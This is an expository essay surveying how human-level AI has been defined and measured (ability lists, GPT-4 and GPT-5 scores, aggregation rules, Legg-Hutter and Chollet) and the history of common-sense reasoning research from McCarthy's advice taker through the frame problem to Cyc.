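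The newest work concentrates on another of Searle's comparisons. He said that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, so there is no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) replies that a simulation would preserve consciousness if consciousness depends only on the algorithm, but not if it depends on the brain's chemistry. The rainstorm comparison assumes that it depends on the chemistry, without arguing for this. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts that simulating consciousness does not automatically produce it, but holds that it may do so if the machine itself has the right causal organization. Researchers would have to test for that organization by intervening on the machine's parts.

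Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend Searle against this kind of answer. They draw on Alexander Lerchner's "abstraction fallacy", the mistake of treating a computational description of a physical process as the process itself. Even when engineers tie the description closely to a real mechanism, someone still has to choose which physical states count as the same and where the system ends, because the physical facts don't determine either. They apply the same argument to robots. A robot's sensors turn heat or light into numbers, its program works only on those numbers, and its motors turn the results into movement, so the program is as cut off from the world as the man in the room.

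This is a more careful version of Searle's argument about the wall, and harder to answer. But it is unclear how much follows from the need to choose a description. Biologists also must decide where a heart begins and ends, and which of its movements count as a beat, yet the heart pumps blood whatever they decide. Bishop and Nasuto think consciousness needs a physical system that organizes and maintains itself, as a living body does through its metabolism. Like Searle, they leave open whether people could build such a system.

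## Which abilities a human-level machine is said to need

Accounts of human-level AI mostly list the same requirements. The machine must reason, even when it is uncertain. It must represent and apply knowledge, including common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, people and events that most adults share and rarely state. It must also plan, learn, communicate in ordinary language, and combine all these abilities in pursuit of a goal. Some lists add seeing, hearing and handling objects, usually as desirable extras.

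Organizing a retirement lunch for twelve colleagues requires every ability on the list. The organizer reasons under uncertainty when guessing how many people will come if three have not replied. Knowledge includes the fact that one guest has a nut allergy. Common sense includes things nobody would write down, such as that a colleague whose plane lands at two cannot be at lunch at noon. Planning means booking the table before sending out the address, and collecting menu choices before the restaurant's deadline. An organizer who learns will avoid the restaurant that lost last year's booking, and one who understands language will realize that "I'll try to drop by" probably means no. Integration, the least obvious item, lets the organizer see that the probable no would cut the party to eleven and that the private room has a minimum of twelve, so the plan needs to change.

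This list largely follows the chapters of the AI textbooks of the 1990s and 2000s, which reflected how researchers had divided up their work. Some of it goes back to the Dartmouth proposal. No experiment produced the list, and no theory of intelligence implies it. In their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig derive four of the items from the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Such a machine would need language to converse, stored knowledge to draw on, reasoning to answer questions, and learning to adapt to new circumstances.

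The list is incomplete as a target because it doesn't specify how much of each ability a machine needs. Deep Blue planned its chess moves and a spam filter learns from examples, but nobody thinks either comes close to human level. Researchers who wanted a testable target have described the abilities in much more detail, described the tasks the machine should be able to complete, or replaced the list with a single quantity.

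### Ability lists borrowed from psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to score these abilities. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory through a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at anagrams are usually good at crosswords too, but no better than others at rotating shapes in their heads, the method treats the two word games as signs of one underlying ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

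Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each 10% of the total. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that a standard list by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, has sixteen, including smell, touch and several kinds of movement. Hendrycks's group left out physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors.

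Common sense gets 2% of the total. It is one of five parts of general knowledge, alongside science, social science, history and culture, and a typical question is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Planning gets 1%, as a part of "on-the-spot reasoning". The sample task is to plan a fourteen-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik, including a meeting in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The only direct flights are between London and each of the other two cities, so London has to come in the middle, and the meeting means Bucharest has to come last. Each of the two travel days counts towards two cities, so the sixteen days of stays fit into fourteen, with days 1 to 7 in Reykjavik, 7 to 10 in London and 10 to 14 in Bucharest.

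These weights are hard to defend as a measure of importance. Planning counts for as much as moving a mouse pointer quickly, which a sample task tests by asking for as many circles as possible in twenty seconds. It counts for a third as much as English usage, which includes spotting typing errors. A machine that lost every mark for common sense and planning, and no others, would still score 97%, though in practice it would lose marks elsewhere too because many of the tests draw on several abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable.

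The small share for common sense is probably due largely to the list's origin in factor analysis, which finds abilities by studying how people differ. If every adult answers a question correctly, the results show no differences between them, so the method can't find the ability behind the answers, however important it is. Common sense is largely the ability to answer such questions. A theory of human differences can therefore help identify abilities such as verbal fluency or reaction time, but is likely to miss those that every adult has and a machine might lack.

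Google DeepMind's list draws on a wider range of psychology and neuroscience. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) name eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions, which keep behaviour directed at a goal. They add two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the basic ones. Tests of these composite faculties provide at least some way to test integration, the vaguest item on the customary list.

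This scheme places common sense under both memory, which includes knowing everyday facts, and problem solving, which includes applying them to a real situation. It counts planning as one of the executive functions. It divides language among perception (understanding a sentence), generation (producing one) and learning (picking up a new language).

Listing common sense twice is an improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 full marks for common sense, which they tested as a kind of knowledge. But Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, reported that the best models of the time did only slightly better than chance when asked whether the events in a video were physically possible. A model could therefore correctly state that a glass bottle breaks on concrete but fail to identify a video of the bottle passing through the floor as impossible. *A Definition of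 AGI* counts that failure under vision.

Burnell and colleagues also propose giving the same tests, under the same conditions, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then reporting where the machine falls in the human range for each faculty. In March 2026 they could present only hypothetical profiles, because good tests were missing for much of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

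The paper describes a system that beats the sample's median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the people sampled, which understates the achievement. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten. The real figure must be higher because people who do well on one faculty tend to do well on the others (the g factor), but a typical adult is still below the median on at least one.

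### What GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

Hendrycks and colleagues applied their framework to two OpenAI language models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). Each ability is worth up to ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
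| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

In another version of the paper, GPT-5 scores 58%. The more important result is that both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in and keep new information. The tests include remembering the plot of a film from last weekend, or formatting a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week. Neither model could do this by itself, because it stopped learning when its training ended and started each conversation afresh. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps, but thought memory would need a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. Khoja put the chance of a public model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030.

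These scores are out of date, and newer ones are hard to find. In August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the framework still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the published scores in November. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd made the reasonable but untested guess that a later model, GPT-5.4, would do better, especially on memory, when run in a harness (the software around a model that feeds it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions).

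### Averages and minimums

The totals in the table are averages, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. A machine that scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth averages 90%, which sounds close to human level, but it fails any rule that requires even 1% in each ability. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

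Other rules fall between the average and the minimum. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. The harmonic mean averages the reciprocals of the scores and then takes the reciprocal of that average, so low scores pull it down more than they do the geometric mean.

| Profile | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
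| Nine at 100%, one at 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| All ten at 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats several ways of combining ability scores as one family. Each raises every score to a power *p*, averages the results, and takes the *p*th root. Setting *p* to 1 gives the ordinary average, letting it approach 0 gives the geometric mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results for every *p* from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

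The exact figures are not very reliable. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using one thousandth would give about 31% from the same test results. The combined figure of 24% is unreliable for the same reason. The method still shows how much the choice of rule matters to a developer. Fourati imagines a successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for memory storage. Its average would be three points higher, while its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

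When people talk about human-level AI, they mean something closer to a minimum level across abilities than an average. A machine that matches people on most cognitive tasks can't entirely lack an ability that most of those tasks use. A bookkeeper who was excellent at arithmetic but forgot every client overnight would soon lose the job. An average makes more sense for a customer who can give the machine only the tasks it does well.

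But a minimum in all ten abilities would be too strict. Someone born deaf might score nothing on auditory processing and still have human-level intelligence. A minimum is also stricter when the list divides abilities more finely. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning but zero on one part of it, working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. When Fourati took the unweighted geometric mean of the parts, the 70% became 5%. With the coarser division, a machine that could not plan at all might still get 90% for reasoning and pass almost any minimum. A sensible rule would require a minimum only in the few abilities that nothing else can replace, probably including learning, reasoning and planning, and average the rest.

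People disagree about whether anything can replace long-term memory. A language model can reread a long record of earlier work each time it starts, but Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", a strength used to hide a weakness. They think it takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give the human volunteers the same tools. They admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, the software and tools around it. For human-level AI, testing the whole system is the better approach, because if a machine can use what it learned days earlier, it hardly matters whether it relied on stored notes. Researchers can test whether such notes still work after several months.

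### Specifying results

Outcome-based definitions of human-level AI specify the work a machine must do, and that work determines which abilities it needs. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of AI at Stanford, proposed replacing Turing's test with an employment test, which would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. OpenAI's charter takes the same approach with its standard of "most economically valuable work". Neither definition mentions common sense or planning, but both abilities matter to the extent that jobs require them, which is considerable. Hotel receptionists, for example, need common sense.

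Other companies' definitions differ in ways that look small. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) quotes Google's definition, AI at least as capable as humans at "most cognitive tasks", and Microsoft's description of a common view, AI that can match people at "all tasks". It also describes the "Economic Turing Test" favoured by Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. An AI passes for a given job if an employer hires it after a trial without realizing it is a machine. Mann would say "transformative AI" had arrived once machines could pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

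Weighting by money is a value judgment, just as giving planning a weight of 1% was. It makes a surgeon count for more than several care assistants and ignores unpaid work such as raising one's own children. Counting jobs has another weakness, because a thousand narrow programs, each doing one job, could together pass Nilsson's test. Nilsson saw this and wanted researchers to build general systems that people could teach to do any of those jobs, the way employers train new staff.

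In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rating AI systems separately on breadth and performance. Performance runs from "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". A competent system does at least as well as half of the adults who have the relevant skill, and a superhuman one does better than all of them. Any of these levels can apply to a narrow or a general system. Deep Blue, for example, rates as a narrow system at the virtuoso level for its chess. Competent AGI must reach the competent level on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately, whereas OpenAI's charter makes it part of the definition of AGI.

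According to Aguilera Briones's *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the scheme classed the leading language models as "emerging AGI", and no public system had then reached "competent AGI", the level that matches most earlier ideas of AGI. The scheme's best feature is its separate scales for generality and performance, which let people agree that a system is general and still argue about how good it is. But "a wide range" of tasks is vague in much the same way as "most" in OpenAI's charter. Fletcher and Vu Khan note that the scheme doesn't settle which tasks should count or how to sample them, so anyone applying it still needs a list.

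### A single quantity

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to do without a list altogether. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they started from their collection of definitions and concluded that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, which can be any system that receives information and chooses actions.
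- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a maze, a card game or a simulated market. It answers each action with new information and a reward, and the rewards define the goal.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which this total is bounded.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reproduces it.
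- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit program about one millionth.
- $\sum_{\mu \in E}$ means adding up the weighted rewards over $E$, the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

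The formula has no separate term for planning but still rewards it, because an agent that gives up a small reward now for a larger one later gets a higher total. It gives almost no weight to common sense, because the set of environments includes every computable world, and knowing about kitchens and hotel guests helps in very few of them. The formula is also a sum, so it has the same weakness as the average of ten abilities. An agent that does brilliantly in a few very simple worlds can outscore one that does well only in complicated worlds, even though people would want to use an agent in a complicated world.

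Nobody can calculate the score exactly. No general method can find the shortest program for every environment, because no program can always determine whether another program will finish running. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests replacing $K$ with a measure that also accounts for a program's running time, and *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) considers a similar substitution. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) tries to turn the definition into a practical test.

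Another, less obvious problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* observes that changing the underlying machine changes $K$ by at most a constant, so one can pick a machine and keep to it. But that constant can still matter, because $K$ is in an exponent. A difference of twenty bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, which could easily reverse the ranking of two agents.

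François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, objected to judging a machine's intelligence by what it can do. Engineers can give a machine almost any skill with enough data or built-in knowledge, so the skill is weak evidence of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. His formula roughly divides the difficulty of the generalization a system achieves by the sum of its prior knowledge and experience, then averages the result over a range of tasks. A child who plays passable chess after a month shows more intelligence by this standard than Deep Blue did in beating Kasparov.

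In Chollet's definition, common sense is part of the starting point. He thought people and machines should begin with the same basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, that some things act on purpose, and how to count small numbers. A machine gets no credit for any extra built-in knowledge and has to learn correspondingly more. Planning is one of the skills the machine has to learn. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to put the idea into practice.

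*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. An elderly judge may learn new software very slowly and still have excellent judgement. The doubt is stronger when the goal is human-level AI. A machine that needed a thousand times more legal text than any lawyer reads could still draft a good contract, and a client would have no reason to mind. Efficiency matters when the client brings a case unlike any in that text. Chollet's measure therefore captures one requirement of human-level AI that lists of skills tend to miss, but it does not replace those lists.

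The same machine can count as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definition considered, only one based on task performance supported the claim. The ten-ability framework, the levels scheme and Chollet's definition did not, and the economic definitions couldn't be applied without data on whether machines were replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, but those details don't affect the basic point that more evidence about a machine can't settle an argument between people who are measuring different things.

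### Whether people are the right yardstick

Most of these definitions compare machines with people, and the simplest objection is that people vary. Fletcher and Vu Khan point out that "human" could mean the best person at each task, a random person or an average. Burnell and colleagues address this by comparing machines with a sample of people, and Morris and colleagues by using percentiles of human performance. An objection that is harder to answer is that a test designed for people may measure something else in a machine.

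Psychologists ask people to repeat a string of digits backwards because those who do it well tend to be good at other things, including reasoning. A person's score on one test is therefore evidence about untested abilities. A few lines of code can reverse a million digits but do nothing else, so whether scores are linked in the same way among machines is a separate question. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that, somewhat surprisingly, AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to the research on human testing.

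A list of human abilities can also leave out what machines do in their own way. Burnell and colleagues accept that some human faculties may not be relevant to machines, and that machines will develop others people lack. For example, people read with their eyes or fingers, while a language model receives text directly. Burnell and colleagues ask only that the model understand a passage at least as well as a person who reads it on a page. They are right to compare results and leave the method open.

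Legg and Hutter's scale completely avoids the objection of human bias, but it does so by giving no special importance to the world people live in, which is a serious drawback. Chollet argued that no intelligence is general without limit, that every measure assumes some range of tasks, and that the human range is the natural one for a machine meant to have humanlike generality. He is clearly right about human-level AI, since the goal is to match people and any test of it must involve them.

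A profile of human abilities is much less suitable for judging how useful or dangerous a machine is. A system could fall well short of human level because it cannot keep a musical beat or remember last week, and still do things no person can. Hendrycks and colleagues say some of the most consequential systems could arrive before AGI as they define it, such as an AI that can design and carry out cyberattacks on power grids.

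## Common sense as a technical problem

Researchers began treating common sense as a programming problem in the late 1950s, when the best programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry but could not work out how to get to the airport. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), John McCarthy proposed a program called the advice taker to fill this gap. He defined a program as having common sense if it automatically works out a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of its existing knowledge and what people tell it.

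McCarthy wanted people to be able to improve the program by telling it things. Programmers of the time gave machines a sequence of orders, whereas people usually instruct each other by describing a situation and saying what they want. A new colleague who hears that the back door sticks will push harder, without needing new instructions for leaving the building. McCarthy ultimately wanted a machine that learned from experience as well as people do, but he argued that before a program could learn something it "must first be capable of being told it".

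### The trip to the airport

In McCarthy's example, the speaker is sitting at his desk at home, his car is also at home, and he wants to be at the airport. The advice taker would start from seventeen premises in a formal language, in which at(I, desk) means that the speaker is at the desk and want(at(I, airport)) gives the goal. In ordinary English they amount to this:

- The speaker is at the desk. The desk and the car are at home, and home and the airport are in the county.
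- If one thing is at a second, and the second is at a third, then the first is at the third.
- Home is walkable and the county is drivable. The speaker can walk between any two places in a walkable area. If he is at the car, he can drive from wherever the car is to any other place in a drivable area.
- After going to a place, the speaker is at that place.
- The speaker wants to be at the airport.
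- If one action leads to a situation in which a second action would lead to the goal, then doing the first and then the second achieves the goal.
- If a series of actions would achieve something the speaker wants, do the first action in the series.

The program would then reason roughly as follows:

1. The desk and the car are both at home, which is walkable, so the speaker can walk from the desk to the car.
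2. Once he has done so, he will be at the car.
3. Home and the airport are both in the county, which is drivable, so from the car he can drive to the airport.
4. Once he has done so, he will be at the airport.
5. Walking to the car and then driving therefore gets him from the desk to the airport.
6. He wants to be at the airport, so he should walk to the car.

The last line is a command, which the program carries out. The program deduces only what to do first, not that the speaker is at the airport. Once he reaches the car, it would reason again from there.

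McCarthy left out the premise that one can drive from home to the airport because he thought including it would be cheating. A county with 100 known places has 9,900 such facts, one for each ordered pair of places, and nobody memorizes them all. He expected any machine that could find its way around as well as a person to have all the premises in memory, except the goal and the speaker's current position. He was less sure how the program would pick out these seventeen premises from everything else in its memory. He tentatively proposed a filing system in which the program would look first for facts filed under wanting to be at the airport, then under wanting to be somewhere, and finally under wanting anything at all.

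Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had worked on machine translation, told the conference that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He complained that a taxi might be cheaper, that the speaker could cancel the flight, and that the example ignored the time of departure and the speed of the car. His main objection concerned the choice of premises. Even if a machine had millions of facts in memory, he did not believe that any program could sort all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones for an arbitrary problem.

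McCarthy replied that he had never meant the example as a practical travel problem. He agreed that the model would have to become more complex, but maintained that the conceptual difficulties already arose at this level and that solving them would make the complexity easy to add. He was right that a toy example could expose the difficulties, since the next three decades of research largely concerned problems visible in this one. But he was far too hopeful about adding the complexity, which stayed hard even after researchers had solved several of the toy versions.

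### What an action leaves unchanged

The facts in the airport example are undated, a flaw Bar-Hillel came close to identifying when he complained about time. After the speaker has walked to the car, the premise that he is at the desk remains, although it is now false. McCarthy later dealt with this by attaching every changeable fact to a situation, meaning the state of affairs after a particular series of actions. The car is at home in the first situation, and the program has to work out whether it is still there in the next.

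This creates the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with a red object in a house. A programmer writes one rule that painting an object gives it the new colour, and another that moving an object puts it in the new position. Someone paints the object blue, then moves it to the garden. The rules imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

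The obvious remedy is to add statements of what each action leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes called these frame axioms. Moving an object does not change its colour, and painting it does not change its position. Two actions and two properties need only two such statements, but a household robot with 50 actions and 200 properties could need up to 50 × 200, or 10,000. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, put the number at about twice that, because they count one statement for a true fact that stays true and another for a false one that stays false. Nearly all of them would be as trivial as the fact that answering the telephone does not change the colour of the kitchen, and the programmer would have to think of every one.

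Raymond Reiter, a Canadian computer scientist, found a neat solution for simple settings in 1991. He assumed that the programmer has already listed every way in which each property can change. If so, a property that no listed cause has affected must have stayed the same, and the programmer can combine everything about it into one statement:

$$F(x, do(a,s)) \equiv P_F(x,a,s) \lor \big(F(x,s) \land \lnot N_F(x,a,s)\big)$$

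- $F$ is a property, such as being broken, and $x$ is the object that has it or lacks it.
- $s$ is a situation, and $do(a,s)$ is the situation after someone performs action $a$ in it.
- $P_F$ gives the conditions in which the action makes the property true.
- $N_F$ gives the conditions in which the action makes it false.
- The other symbols stand for "if and only if" ($\equiv$), "or" ($\lor$), "and" ($\land$) and "not" ($\lnot$).

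In Brachman and Levesque's example, an object is broken after an action if and only if the action was dropping it and it is fragile, the action was a bomb exploding next to it, or it was already broken and the action was not repairing it. Because this statement covers every action and does not mention painting, painting can neither break a vase nor mend one. The robot now needs 200 of these statements, one for each property, plus 50 statements giving the conditions in which each action is possible, and an assumption that actions with different names are different. Each of the 200 statements stays short as long as few actions affect its property.

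The weak point is the assumption that the list of causes is complete. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure* gives the example of a wall that changes colour if and only if someone paints or wallpapers it. This rule fails if the wall fades in the sun or a child draws on it with crayons. Indirect effects cause similar trouble, such as when a robot moves a cup and the spoon in it moves too. The basic version also requires every action to have one definite result, which excludes tossing a coin, and it can't represent events the robot doesn't know about or two actions at the same time. Researchers have since extended it to cover many of these cases.

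Reiter's method also reduces the number of statements someone must write more than it reduces the computation. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, gave the example of a nephew who kills his aunt by pouring poisoned milk into her tea. To conclude that drinking the tea killed her, a program must first establish that she was still alive after he poured the milk. Reiter's statements imply that she was, without a frame axiom for that case, but the program still needs a separate inference to carry the fact past that action. Carrying 200 facts through 100 actions this way would take 20,000 inferences. Thielscher's alternative treats the whole state of the world as one object. Each action removes some facts from it and adds others, and the rest carry over without further inference.

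With solutions like these available, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved". That is fair for the 1969 problem of how to state in logic what doesn't change. But the solutions don't settle Bar-Hillel's question of how a machine with a great deal of knowledge could decide which of it matters.

### What an action needs in order to work

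The frame problem is about the consequences of an action, while the qualification problem is about its preconditions. McCarthy illustrated the qualification problem in *Circumscription* (1980) with the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and compatible, and the boat must not leak. Someone can always think of another requirement, so a machine that had to check them all before setting off would never start.

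Reiter's solution doesn't help here, because the programmer has to supply each action's preconditions. Brachman and Levesque's robot can pick up an object if and only if the robot is holding nothing, the object is not too heavy, and the two are next to each other. By that rule, it can pick up a cup glued to the table. The programmer can add a condition about glue, but the rule would still not cover other cases, such as a cup frozen to a shelf.

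McCarthy also described giving someone a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. The listener suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by the bridge. When told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, he answers that it doesn't rule one out, and then proposes a helicopter. When the questioner reveals the solution, he objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

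Each of his points is logically correct. The text of the puzzle does not imply that there is no bridge or that the boat is sound. People assume both without noticing, but drop the first assumption at once if they hear that there is a bridge a mile upstream. McCarthy wanted a logic that would let a machine do the same.

### Withdrawing a conclusion

Ordinary logic does not allow new premises to overturn a conclusion. The original proof uses only the original premises, so it still holds when more are added. Logicians call this property monotonicity. It is valuable in mathematics, where proving a new theorem should not invalidate an earlier one.

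The standard example of the difficulty is a bird called Tweety. Suppose a program has the premise that all birds fly and learns that Tweety is a bird. It concludes that Tweety flies. It then learns that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly. The first proof is still valid, so the program can now prove both that Tweety flies and that it doesn't, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. The programmer could restrict the rule to birds that are not penguins, ostriches or kiwis and have no broken wings. But this is the qualification problem again, and the program also can't conclude that Tweety flies until it has proved that none of the exceptions applies.

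Default reasoning replaces the universal rule with a weaker one. If a program knows that Tweety is a bird, and nothing it knows implies that Tweety cannot fly, it concludes that Tweety flies. The conclusion depends partly on a lack of information, so learning more can give the program what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* calls "good reasons to retract this inference". Logics that permit this are called non-monotonic, and the encyclopedia's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* dates three influential versions to 1980. One, by Reiter, added default rules to ordinary logic. Another, by Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle, extended the language of the logic so that it could express that a statement can't be disproved.

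McCarthy's own version was circumscription, which assumes that the only exceptions are those the known facts require. The rule for boats becomes "a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it." If the facts don't imply a leak, a missing oar or a sea monster, the program assumes that nothing prevents the crossing. Similarly, it assumes there is no bridge unless the facts imply one, and it drops that assumption if it later learns of a bridge.

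Some researchers suggested using probabilities instead, since a bridge is merely improbable. McCarthy answered that people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before they consider sea monsters, so they have nothing to assign a probability to. This is a good description of how people think, but by the end of the 1980s, programs that calculated with numerical probabilities were clearly better than non-monotonic logic for many applications.

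Default rules can also conflict. Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, and Richard Nixon was both. A program with these two rules can reach either of two consistent sets of conclusions about Nixon, depending on which rule it applies first. Drawing no conclusion seems right in this case. Such conflicts became a problem when one arose in a story with only one sensible ending.

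### The Yale shooting problem

Researchers had assumed they could solve the frame problem with the default rule that facts stay true unless something abnormal happens to them. Hanks and McDermott (1986) tested this at Yale in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, using a short story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person who was alive at the start. Shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them, which counts as abnormal for the fact that they were alive. Nothing is abnormal about waiting, so the person should be dead at the end.

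Circumscription looks for versions of the story with as few abnormalities as the facts allow. There has to be at least one, because the person can't stay alive while the gun stays loaded. Two versions have exactly one:

| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The one abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended version | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded | Dead | Being alive ends with the shot |
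| Unintended version | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded | Alive | Being loaded ends during the wait |

In the second version the gun mysteriously unloads itself. No person would consider this, but by the logic's standard it is as good as the first version. The program can therefore conclude only what is true in both, which is that the person is either alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott showed that Reiter's default logic and McDermott's own logic failed in the same way.

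They also found that the two versions come from reasoning in different directions. Reasoning forwards, and assuming at each step that things are normal, produces the intended version. Reasoning backwards produces the other, because if we assume that the person normally survives the shot, the gun must have been empty. People reason forwards because causes come before effects, but none of the three logics reflected that.

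Yoav Shoham proposed one repair, which was to prefer versions in which abnormal things happen as late as possible. It works for this story, but Hanks and McDermott noted that if several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to suppose that the gun was no longer loaded. Their deeper complaint was that the answer now depended entirely on the preference for late abnormalities. Researchers had originally hoped that one simple addition to logic would capture default reasoning in every subject. If each subject needs its own preference, someone has to discover it by other means, and the logic is only a way to write it down.

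A reviewer of *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection*, a longer treatment of the problem by the same pair, thought their axioms described the story badly and that their claim that such logics were "inherently incapable" of this reasoning was at best unproved. The reviewer had a point, since later formalisms handle the story correctly. In *Example*, a University of Texas tutorial for a reasoning program called CCalc, the program finds exactly two answers to a version of the story, and the person is dead in both. But it took able logicians years to get a computer to conclude that a man shot with a loaded gun dies, and the complaint about finding a new preference for each subject still stands.

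### Writing it all down

Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to give a computer everyday knowledge. He began it at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and continued it from the mid-1990s at his own company, Cycorp. Lenat thought that programs were brittle because they lacked the millions of facts that people take for granted, and that the only way to supply those facts was to write them in by hand.

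Cyc's staff wrote facts and rules in a formal language based on logic, with defaults for rules that have exceptions. They looked for facts that writers assume readers already know, such as that a person can't be in two places at once or that dead people stay dead. They also divided the knowledge into contexts, so that Cyc could include both the fact that vampires do not exist and, only within the context of the novel, the fact that Dracula is a vampire. General theorem proving was too slow for a collection this large, so they added many reasoning methods specialized for particular kinds of questions.

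Hand-written knowledge had odd gaps. In a story Lenat told, Cyc's knowledge base included the rule that people have no electrical parts. When the system was given the fact that a man called Fred was shaving with an electric razor, it generated a question about whether Fred was still a person while he shaved.

The writer Yuxi Liu estimated in 2025 that Cyc had grown to about 30 million assertions, at a cost of some $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. Its paying users included the Cleveland Clinic, where it helped researchers find patients who matched the requirements of a study. It could also show every step behind an answer, which is valuable in medicine. Lenat had expected Cyc to learn the rest by reading once it contained enough knowledge, but this never happened on the scale he hoped for. People were still entering knowledge into Cyc when he died in 2023.

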